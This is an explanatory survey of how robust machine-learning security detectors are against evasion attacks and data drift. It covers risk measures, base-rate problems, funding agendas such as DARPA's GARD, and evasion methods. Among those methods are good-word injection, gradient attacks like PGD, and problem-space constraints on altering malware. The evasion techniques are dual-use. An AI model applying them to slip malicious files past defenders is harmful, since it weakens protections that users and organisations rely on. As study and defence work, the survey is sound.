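# Robustness of machine learning in security applications against attacks and distribution shift

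## What does it mean for a security detector to be robust?

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a rule to labelled examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Security teams use it to sort files, messages and network connections into malicious and benign, since far more of these arrive each day than people could inspect. A trained model that does this sorting is called a detector. A detector is robust to the degree that its labels stay correct when its inputs differ from the examples it was trained on. In security, inputs differ because attackers alter theirs to get past the detector, and because ordinary software and traffic change over time and vary from place to place.

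The first problem dates back to at least 2004, when researchers defeated simple spam filters with altered emails, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the guide to the field's terms from the US standards agency NIST.

### One file through a detector

When an email attachment is a Windows program that nobody in the company has seen before, several checks run in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, reconstructed the usual order from security vendors' public documentation. Blocklists and signatures, which match known malware, come first. If these are inconclusive, a static model examines the file without running it. If that is also inconclusive, the program runs on the user's machine while a behavioural model monitors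 the files it touches and the processes it starts.

The static model works on numbers computed from the program. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of this step, covering 3.2 million files, with code that turns each file into 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, the presence of 76 strings or patterns that hint at behaviour, details of the digital signature, and the warnings a parser raises when reading the headers. Researchers call these numbers the feature space and the real programs, emails or traffic the problem space. The difference matters because an attacker has to change a working program, while the detector reacts only to the numbers.

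The model then reduces the numbers to one score. The EMBER2024 model is a long series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the score reaches a threshold, τ, the software treats the file as malicious and may quarantine it, delete it or alert an analyst. Raising τ gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so a detector's performance is a curve that pairs two rates at each threshold. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 model caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on files that first appeared in the twelve weeks after its training year.

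It takes time to learn which files are malicious. Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and made sure that every apparently benign file had a fresh scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest. The labels therefore come from the combined later results of other detectors, and the test leaves out the doubtful files. Some earlier studies discarded every file on which fewer than 20 products agreed. Kaya and colleagues found that this would have removed over a quarter of the programs that a real product had to classify.

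The new labels go into the next training set, the vendor retrains the model, and the cycle starts again.

Much the same cycle occurs, with different features, in spam filtering, phishing detection on web pages, intrusion detection on network traffic and system logs, and payment fraud detection. It also occurs in content filtering, which screens uploads and, more recently, prompts sent to language models.

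### Three kinds of risk

Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a detector's error rate on held-out files is a fair estimate of its error rate on next week's files, and the estimate gets more precise as the number of held-out files grows.

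An attacker violates both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed (IID). A malware author who finds a version that evades the detector will send it repeatedly, so new inputs depend on the detector's earlier answers. These inputs also concentrate where the detector is wrong, which changes the distribution. The call for a 2018 workshop on security in machine learning at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gave the IID assumption as the main sign that researchers had designed learning algorithms for benign environments.

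Measuring robustness therefore takes more than one number. We write f for the detector, x for an input, y for its true label, L for a loss that is 1 when the detector errs and 0 when it is right, and E for the average.

Ordinary risk is the expected error on inputs from the distribution D that also produced the training data:

R(f; D) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) from D.

Robust risk is the expected worst error over A(x), the set of changed versions of x that are open to the attacker:

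R(f; D, A) = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ], with (x, y) from D.

Shifted risk is the expected error on some other distribution Q, for example next year's files:

R(f; Q) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) from Q.

The attacker may leave the file unchanged, so A(x) contains x itself and robust risk is never below ordinary risk. For benign files, A(x) usually contains only x, because the people who write them have no reason to evade detection. Shifted risk can be higher or lower than either of the other two, since next year's files might be harder or easier to classify.

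Current theory keeps this form. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), a "perturbation map" assigns each input its set of permitted changes, and every result is relative to that map. Robust risk concerns inputs altered at the time of use. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) explicitly distinguishes this from the problem of learning well from a training set that someone has corrupted.

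A toy example shows how much the three can differ. It has a test set of 100 malicious and 100 benign programs, and three detectors that each use one clue.

The first detector flags programs that contain no help text. It misses 2 malicious programs and wrongly flags 2 benign ones, so its ordinary risk is 4 in 200, or 2%. If an attacker can add text to a finished program but change nothing else, every malicious program can get through, and with the 2 false alarms the robust risk is 102 in 200. The second detector flags programs that contact a server on a list of known bad addresses. It misses 3 malicious programs and wrongly flags 1 benign one, which is again 2%, and added text does not affect it. But by next year most criminals have moved to new servers, and it misses 90. The third detector flags programs that encrypt many documents at once. It misses 10 programs that quietly steal data and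 wrongly flags 10 backup tools, and those numbers stay the same under attack and next year.

| Detector's clue | Ordinary risk | Robust risk (attacker can add text) | Shifted risk (next year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help text | 2% | 51% | 2% |
| Known bad server | 2% | 2% | 45.5% |
| Encrypts many documents | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A contest scored on ordinary risk would rank the third detector last. Robust risk also depends on what A(x) contains. If the attacker can also rent a new server, the second detector's robust risk rises from 2% to 50.5%.

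Real detectors can both perform worse over time and be evaded by deliberate attacks. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) trained seven kinds of Android malware detector and tracked their performance over three years. It measured performance by F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale to 100. The average F1 was 80.4 in the first month and 26.7 over the whole three years. The paper also tested an attack on malware that the detectors had caught in its original form. The attack succeeded 94% of the time when it received only the detectors' verdicts, and almost always when it had full access to the detectors.

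Each remedy also improved one kind of robustness but did little for the other. Monthly retraining on newly labelled apps raised the three-year F1 to 49.8, but the two attacks still succeeded 88% and 98% of the time. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked versions of the malware, cut the success rate of those attacks to below 1% but left F1 at 29.5. McFadden and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal". Combining the remedies did well on both measures, so the goals are compatible. Some benchmarks already assess the two separately, such as the one in *DeepTrust* (2025), which has a separate track for robustness to drift.

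Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Concept drift is shift that builds up over time. It keeps the detectors in *McNdroid* (2026), which were trained on Android apps from 2013, far below their IID scores in later years. Shift can also be present from the first day of use. Kaya and colleagues studied behavioural detectors that caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when the programs ran in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. On recordings from customers' computers in the same period, detectors trained in the sandbox caught about 17%. Programs behave differently on different machines, and some malware stays inactive in a sandbox. Another part of the gap arises because the detector receives only the programs that earlier checks could not classify. Adjusting the test set for this alone lowered the detection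 rate from about 95% to about 60%.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Robust risk is undefined until someone specifies A(x), so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of testing deployed products with millions of users, treats defining a threat model as the first step in securing any system.

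Most work on detectors studies evasion, in which an attacker alters a malicious input once the detector is in use so that the detector calls it benign. The altered input is an adversarial example, meaning an input deliberately changed to make a model err without changing the input's true class. A program that evades detection because the change broke it does not count, since it is no longer malware. Vassilev and colleagues also list making the system unusable for everyone else and extracting private information from it as attackers' goals.

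Attacks vary in how much the attacker knows about the detector. At one extreme, a white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals and so compute which changes would lower its score fastest. At the other, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or practise on a substitute model. Black-box attacks are closer to what most criminals could do, but defenders still test against white-box attacks because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. For the same reason, a serious test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

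The hardest part to specify is what the attacker can change. Research on images adopted a convenient assumption early on, that every altered image lies within a small distance ε of the original. The share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under such changes became known as robust accuracy. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this assumption fits few real deployments. Most attackers cannot make such finely measured changes to a model's input, and those who can do not have to keep them small. A malware author does not need the new file to resemble the old one, as long as it still does its job. So A(x) is something like "every program that does the same harm", a huge set that nobody can list. Experiments search only part of this set, so an attack's success rate is a lower bound on the robust risk, which may be much higher.

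McFadden and colleagues showed that a detector's robustness can depend heavily on which program changes the attacker can use. They hardened detectors against half of the changes in their set. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while an attacker who could use the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time against the same detectors.

Attackers can also act earlier, during training, by corrupting the data from which a model learns. This is called poisoning. The retraining step in the pipeline gives them a way to do it, because new training sets include files that attackers have sent. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model err on any input containing it.

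A detector can also abstain, which means declining to classify an input and passing it to a person or a slower check. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that sends uncertain pages to security analysts. How much abstention helps depends on how many inputs the detector has to pass on. Kaya and colleagues let their sandbox-trained model reject inputs that looked unfamiliar. At a setting that rejected 15% of sandbox recordings, the model rejected 68% of the malware recordings from customers' machines and 46% of the benign ones, and it still caught only about a quarter of the remaining malware.

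### Why false alarms set the limit

*Silent Blindness* (2026) studies hardware malware detectors that send every flagged program to a slower software check. Missing malware is therefore a security failure, while a false alarm only triggers an unnecessary check, though the work these checks add is easy to underestimate.

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious, using a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. The detector catches 99 of the malicious files, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. An analyst who checks the alarms finds malware in about one of every eleven.

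The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If a share π of inputs is malicious, t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, precision depends mainly on f. In the example, raising t from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm a day and leaves precision at 9%. Cutting f to 0.01% instead leaves about 100 false alarms a day alongside the 99 true ones, which raises precision to about one half.

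Ordinary risk is a poor measure here because it weights every error equally. The detector errs on about 1,001 files in the million, while a program that calls every file benign errs on only 100 and so has about a tenth of the detector's risk. Security researchers therefore report false positives and misses separately, or give misses a larger loss.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument into computer security. It imagines a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only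 about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to alarms that were so often false.

Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the numbers of intrusions and records. He had even less evidence about how security staff react to false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the 2000 journal version, he reported finding no experiments on the question and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. The arithmetic does not depend on these assumptions or studies.

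The base-rate problem applies equally to newer threats. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but this falls to 8.3% if 0.1% are attacks and 0.9% if 0.01% are. The area under the curve of true against false positive rates, a popular summary score, would be the same in all three cases.

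A detector that scans few items can tolerate a higher false positive rate than one that scans many. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public library of Python packages, a threshold set for 0.1% false positives produced 2.48 true and 2.18 false alarms a day. A company that used far fewer packages could use a threshold set for 10%, which gave its engineers 1.24 false alarms a day to review. No attack reached the company during the trial, so the detector's true positive rate there is unknown.

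Large-scale malware scanning is not such an exception. Joyce and colleagues note that many tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, whereas the main result usually reported, including in their own paper, is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. For the million files above, a detector with a 94.48% true positive rate at that setting would raise 94 true alarms and roughly 10,000 false ones.

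Detectors do even worse when malware is both rare and hard to detect. Joyce and colleagues tested their model on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had at first missed, mixed with ordinary benign files. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on this one. Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of malware, which was half of the ordinary test set but about 2% of this one. But the model scored 0.899 on a third set with under 1% malware, all of it from families absent from the training data, so most of the drop must come from the evasive files themselves.

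A very low false positive rate can also make a detector less robust. For a given model, the defender lowers the false positive rate by raising the threshold τ, so that more scores count as benign. An attacker who could bring a malicious file's score below the old threshold can also bring it below the new one, and may now succeed with other files too. Robust risk on malicious files therefore stays the same or rises as the false positive rate falls.

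## What have researchers and governments asked the field to solve?

Two years after the early attacks on spam filters, five computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, put the problem in general terms for the first time in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). They pointed out that spam filters and intrusion detectors use learning because it adapts to changing inputs, but that attackers can target the learning algorithm itself. Barreno and colleagues sorted the possible attacks into types, proposed defences and listed open problems. They also built a mathematical model that gives a lower bound on the effort an attack needs to succeed, much as cryptographers judge a cipher by how much computation it would take to break it.

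In a companion paper, Barreno and colleagues used their classification to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter. They asked how to determine whether a learning system "satisfies requirements for secure learning". Answering that question requires a written set of requirements, which researchers were still asking for in 2018 and 2021.

Three of the five Berkeley authors helped run a September 2012 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In the manifesto that followed, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), the organisers wrote that attackers were changing their behaviour in response to learned detectors, and that little research existed on methods with provable robustness. Their open problems included familiar tasks such as detecting attacks and analysing malware, and they wanted "new formal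 approaches with provable security guarantees". They also expected security problems wherever else people relied on learning from data, such as in plagiarism detection, copyright enforcement and biometrics.

### The 2018 workshop for US intelligence

US intelligence agencies collect more material than their analysts can read, and they wanted to know how far to trust software that sifts it. On 11 and 12 December 2018, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop in Berkeley with funding from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019) records what the speakers said. The views are those of individuals, and the Academies did not endorse them.

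The organisers asked speakers to do four things: assess the algorithms that turn mixed data into intelligence products and flag anomalies; discuss statistical methods for expressing a model's uncertainty, tracking how errors spread and managing risk; suggest how to make sure that machine-generated products compare well with the work of trained analysts; and propose responses to people who manipulate input data to exploit weaknesses in the algorithms. Only the last theme is explicitly about attackers. Most of the speakers worked on images or video, so the workshop is better evidence of what researchers expected from robust learning in general than of what they expected from malware detection.

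The organisers also asked speakers which capabilities to expect in 3 to 5 years and which in 5 to 10, as a guide to future investment. Counted from the workshop, the shorter period ended between December 2021 and December 2023, and the longer one ends between December 2023 and December 2028. The entries that bear most closely on attacks and changing data were these:

| Speaker | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 10 years |
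|---|---|---|
| Anish Athalye, MIT | More use of AI to attack real systems; more realistic attacks by malicious actors; more principled evaluation of defences; provable or certifiable defences | Better security, with answers to "what is an adversarial example?", "what is the specification of a machine learning system?" and how a machine should behave on a given input |
| Joysula Rao, IBM | AI techniques for defence; AI-powered attacks | Methods for developing provable security |
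| Terry Boult, University of Colorado | Algorithms that recognise unfamiliar kinds of input, where inputs have few or moderately many features | The same for inputs with very many features |
| Rama Chellappa, University of Maryland | More theoretical analysis; study of how people and machines can thwart attacks together | Networks that keep changing their own configuration, with guaranteed performance |
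| Judy Hoffman, Georgia Tech | Effective measures of uncertainty; better recognition of when things have changed | No entry |

These forecasts include no probabilities or criteria for success, and some read more like wishes than predictions.

Athalye made the most specific predictions, expecting certifiable defences years before an agreed definition of an adversarial example. A certifiable defence comes with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer on a given input. Researchers can prove this for a convenient set of changes, such as all images within a small distance of the original, without knowing whether it is the right set. Choosing the right set requires specifying what the model is supposed to do, which Athalye expected to take longer. Rao expected provable security only in the later period, though the phrase may cover whole systems as well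 as single models. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland was more pessimistic than either, telling the workshop that robustness to attack has fundamental limits that no design can overcome.

Casola and Ali also recorded a dispute over what the field rewards. After Rao's talk, a participant remarked that academics seemed to get more credit, and more chances to publish, for attacks than for defences. Rao agreed that attack papers were getting more attention, but said that the hard work was in building secure systems and that some of the best minds were doing it. Another participant thought the bias favoured defences, saying that conferences had accepted many defence papers with weak solutions and disingenuous messages, and that the field needed more effective attack papers.

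Both could be right, because attack papers may get more attention once published even if weak defence papers are accepted too easily. Some evidence from the workshop supported the complaint about defences. Dawn Song of Berkeley counted more than 100 defences proposed in the previous 18 months and considered none sufficient. Athalye said that many defences submitted to a leading 2018 conference were not robust. Neither observation shows how reviewers treated attack papers. When Goldstein later asked whether anyone who publishes an attack has a moral duty to propose a defence too, Song answered that an attack without a defence is still progress.

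### DARPA's GARD programme

Two months after the workshop, DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, asked for proposals on much the same problem. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes an arms race in which each new defence prompted an attack that got past it, and a field growing pessimistic. The 48-month programme was meant to produce a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test defences in realistic scenarios. It covered both evasion and poisoning attacks.

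Unusually for a research agenda, this one had numerical targets. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA defined two scores:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

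For images, DARPA set targets for two scores. The first is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a new defence recovers. The second divides that recovery by the recovery from an existing defence, such as adversarial training. The scores had to exceed 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, which lasted a year, and 0.95 and 3 by the last phase. Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly, an attack cuts this to 10%, and the existing defence brings it back to 30%. A new defence would then need an accuracy just over 36% to meet the first-phase targets and above 86% to meet those of the last phase.

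Whether a new defence could meet the improvement targets depended as much on how weak the existing defence was as on how good the new one was. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so a threefold improvement is possible only if the existing defence recovers no more than a third of the loss. The final target for sound and video was a hundredfold improvement, which is possible only if the existing defence recovers at most 1% of the loss.

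DARPA also required every team developing defences to work on still images and on either audio or video. It did not require work on program files or network traffic. It excluded privacy, ordinary cybersecurity and methods that only detect attacks, although a defence could include detection. Researchers were not to invent new attacks to advance their work. DARPA would instead rely on published attacks, which the team running the tests could adapt to each scenario. Anyone who agreed with the anonymous participant in Berkeley would have thought this restriction a mistake, because it could leave new defences untested against adaptive attacks.

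The programme's most visible products are testing tools. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of Armory, a testbed where researchers can run a defence repeatedly against known attacks and vary the scenario. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD but which the programme extended. The release also included APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors, and a Google collection of defences known to be broken, on which researchers could practise finding faults. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said the programme was copying cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a design had improved it.

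In March 2024, Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the agency had passed some of these tools to the defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek called the programme's defences state of the art but, in DefenseScoop's account, did not say whether they had met its 2019 targets.

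### Agendas from 2021 to 2025

While GARD was running, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the German Research Foundation, the main public funders of university research in their countries, drew up a joint agenda. *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021) summarises the workshops they held. Its security goals include models whose properties can be formally verified, a science of choosing and maintaining training data, and ways to build safe systems around models that will always make mistakes.

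McDaniel and colleagues wrote that verification techniques could then handle only small models and that nobody had settled which properties to verify. They wanted a language in which designers could state what a model must do and how much error is tolerable. They called the lack of agreement on realistic threat models one of the most controversial matters in the field. They also warned that duplicating models would not be enough to make a system safe, although engineers have long used duplication to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, because an attack that fools one model often fools another.

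Dagstuhl took up the subject again in July 2022, with Pavel Laskov among the organisers as in 2012. Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, in *Security of Machine Learning*, gave the participants four groups of questions:

- **Attacks:** which are most likely in practice, how do existing ones fall short of that, and where besides images will they occur?
- **Defences:** can learning be secure in all settings, which threat models are likely, and can defences be useful under them?
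- **Foundations:** can anyone define robustness to attack formally, and what guarantees can theory be expected to give?
- **Explanations:** how do attacks relate to explanations of a model's decisions, and can people trust such explanations?

Ten years after the first workshop asked for provable guarantees, Biggio and colleagues wrote that most proposed defences were heuristic and lacked formal guarantees of how they would perform in use. Researchers had also become more cautious, moving from asking for guarantees in 2013 to asking in 2022 what kind of guarantee was reasonable to expect.

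The next year, McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023) criticised existing proofs more directly in *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*, which set out research needs for the NSF's security programme over the coming decade. They explained that provable robustness is appealing because it covers every attack within some constraint, including attacks adapted to the defence. But they wrote that existing techniques "assume threat models that are often unrealistic in real-world applications", and therefore asked for new mathematics and tools that would give guarantees under realistic threat models.

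That complaint rests on judgment, not a survey of methods. The document drew heavily on a workshop with 87 attendees, only six of them from industry, and McDaniel and Koushanfar acknowledge that some passages copy notes from small discussion groups verbatim. Still, it agrees with Evtimov and colleagues' objection to the small-distance assumption.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats robustness as an engineering problem. It covers machines that can physically hurt people, such as automated vehicles and medical robots, and does not focus on purely digital systems. The committee noted that the best accuracy on a standard set of photographs was 97.0%, while safety-critical systems are commonly required to make no more than one error in a billion. The photograph classifier errs 30 million times as often as that requirement allows. The committee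 did not expect better learning alone to close the gap. It wanted engineers to add other sensors and fault detection, and to build models that flag uncertain predictions.

In its research agenda, the National Academies committee called for learning algorithms that stay accurate when the distribution of inputs changes, reliable measures of uncertainty, and verification that works on large models. It judged current verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best models for perception, and thought it infeasible to scale them up enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for the very large models behind chatbots. The committee also wrote that proofs about small changes to an image are useful against malicious attacks, but that in most applications changes such as different weather matter more, and simple image changes often cannot describe them.

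### Requests that recur and requests that lapsed

Several requests come back every few years:

| Request | Years in which researchers or funders made it |
|---|---|
| Proofs or guarantees of robustness | 2013, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025 |
| Realistic threat models or attack scenarios | 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023 |
| Better data | 2018, 2021, 2023, 2025 |
| Models that cope with changing data | 2018, 2021, 2022, 2025 |
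| A way to specify what a model should do | 2018, 2021, 2025 |

The request for data has changed least. At the 2018 workshop, Anthony Hoogs of the software company Kitware complained that government programmes kept their data closed, so reviewers rejected papers they could not check. Boult added that the practice was bad for science. In 2023 McDaniel and Koushanfar wrote that the lack of realistic data had "seriously hindered" research on learning for security. Such data often contain private or commercially sensitive details, many labels are missing or wrong, and most datasets are badly imbalanced. A separate NSF workshop report (2023) added that most researchers could not easily get the computing power to use large collections of security data.

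Reviewing habits may make this worse. At the 2022 seminar, Giovanni Apruzzese described how top security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times. Reviewers kept objecting to missing details about its unfamiliar data, although the details were in the appendix. By his account, papers that use well-known data sets get published with very little such information, even though some of those sets have documented flaws. This is one researcher's story about his own paper, but it suggests why researchers might be slow to adopt new data sets even after they are published.

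Other earlier requests became less prominent in GARD. Its main scores measure accuracy and don't include a lower bound on the attacker's work, an idea from 2006. DARPA did, however, ask researchers to calculate what a defence costs and to record how many queries an attack needs. The intelligence agencies had wanted to compare software with trained analysts, but GARD compared models only with other models.

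Security detection was the subject of the 2006 and 2013 agendas, but two of the largest later efforts gave it little attention. DARPA built its tests around images, sound and video, and the 2025 committee concentrated on physical machines. DARPA also excluded general robustness to noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance, while the 2025 committee focused mostly on unintended changes. A malware detector has to withstand both deliberate attacks and unintended changes. McDaniel and Koushanfar came closer to the detector's situation when they asked for threat models that account for time and what attackers can do in the problem space.

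## How does an attacker get malicious input past a learned detector?

The easiest detector to evade is one that simply adds up points. Suppose that it has a weight for each feature, sums the weights of the features it finds in a file, and raises an alarm if the total is 1 or more. A malicious file runs a hidden script (weight 1.5) and contacts an unknown server (weight 1.0), so it scores 2.5. The malware needs both, so the attacker cannot take them out. But the model also learned negative weights for things that were more common in the benign training files: a help page (−0.8), a licence text (−0.5) and a set of icons (−0.4). None of these stops the malware from working, so the attacker adds all three:

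2.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.8

The file now passes the detector and is just as harmful. Spammers do the same when they pad a message with words that are common in legitimate email and rare in spam. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) call this good-word injection in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*.

The defender could lower the threshold to 0.7 and catch this file, but that would also cause more false alarms. An attacker who expects this will keep adding harmless features after the detector stops flagging the file, so that its score stays below a lowered threshold too.

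### Following the gradient

Most detectors are more complex than a weighted sum of features. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of weights to read off. An attacker who can inspect the model can compute its gradient, which contains, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights and is the same for every file, but a neural network's gradient varies with the input, so the attacker uses it to change the input slightly, recomputes it and repeats.

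The usual version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a rule for getting from one step to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

- x is the list of features of the original input, and xₜ is the altered version after t steps.
- y is the true label, and θ stands for the model's learned parameters.
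- L is the loss. The 0-or-1 loss in the definitions of risk is flat almost everywhere, so the attack uses a smooth one, which grows as the model becomes less confident of the true label.
- ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the features. The sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 for each feature.
- α is the size of the step.
- Π is the projection. If a step has left the set S of permitted changes around x, Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point.

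For example, an attack might start with a pixel of brightness 0.50, use a step size of 0.01, and allow no pixel to change by more than 0.03. If the gradient keeps the same sign, three steps bring the pixel to 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

PGD tries to find the worst case that robust risk measures, but it could get stuck at a point that is only moderately bad. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients, though they could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

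Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented in 2013. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits them with the first evasion of learned models by numerical optimisation, before anyone had found adversarial examples for deep networks.

The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a detector that scored files by a weighted sum of these counts missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Its gradient was constant, so the attack kept raising the same count until it reached a cap, then moved on to the keyword with the next most useful weight.

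In the same experiment, the attack evaded neural networks much less often because their output was almost flat for most malicious files. The gradient was close to zero, so the attack stopped before it had found a way past the detector. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each altered file towards known benign ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often. A gradient attack may therefore fail only because the gradient is uninformative, even when the detector can be evaded.

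### A program is not a picture

The usual limit on the size of an attacker's change makes some sense for images, because people judge what an image shows and a large enough change would alter their judgment. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to malware, because whether a file is malicious depends only on what it does.

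The attacker must also keep the input valid. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the permitted changes by a bound on their size and by rules that keep the input valid. These rules are trivial for images, since any combination of pixel values within the normal range is a valid image. Programs are harder to change because most combinations of bytes don't run. Demetrio and colleagues warn that one misplaced byte will most likely corrupt the whole file.

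Features also depend on each other. Most internet traffic uses one of two protocols, TCP and UDP, and only TCP connections carry certain control flags. An attack that adjusts each feature separately can produce a UDP connection with TCP flags, which cannot exist. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, inferred such rules from a dataset of network intrusions and another of phishing pages. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the rules.

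When Sheatsley and colleagues adjusted the adversarial examples to obey the rules, the models' accuracy under attack rose by up to 34%. Part of this rise came from the scoring, which counted every example they could not repair as correctly classified. This is fair only if the real system discards impossible inputs. Their intrusion data also derive from a 1999 collection, so the percentages may not hold for modern traffic.

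Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put the difficulty in general terms. A gradient attack ends with a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a real program with those numbers as its features, and usually no procedure leads from the numbers back to a program. The attacker therefore has to alter the real object, under four constraints:

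1. Available transformations: what the attacker is able to change. Some attackers can add code to a program but cannot safely remove any.
2. Preserved semantics: what has to stay the same, above all the malicious behaviour. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice the attacker runs tests.
3. Plausibility: the object has to look genuine to a person who inspects it.
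4. Robustness to preprocessing: the change has to survive whatever happens to the object before the model sees it, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

The file must look plausible to a person, though the standard is less strict than for images. An analyst who opens it only has to believe that it is an ordinary program.

These constraints have a cost that a feature-space attack never meets. Let z be the original program, φ the procedure that computes its features x = φ(z), and T the attacker's alteration. The attacker wants to change the features by some amount δ but gets

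φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Code that calls a function also needs the libraries that function depends on and valid inputs for it, and all of these have features of their own. In the toy example, suppose the help page works only if the program also requests network access, which has a weight of 0.3. The three additions then bring the score to 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the detector still raises an alarm.

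Side effects are unrelated to the gradient, so they can help the attacker as easily as they can hurt. Pierazzi and colleagues compare them to the projection in PGD, since both result from forcing a desired point back into the permitted set. PGD can calculate the nearest permitted point directly, but nobody can write a formula for the set of working programs, so the attacker has to search by trying alterations.

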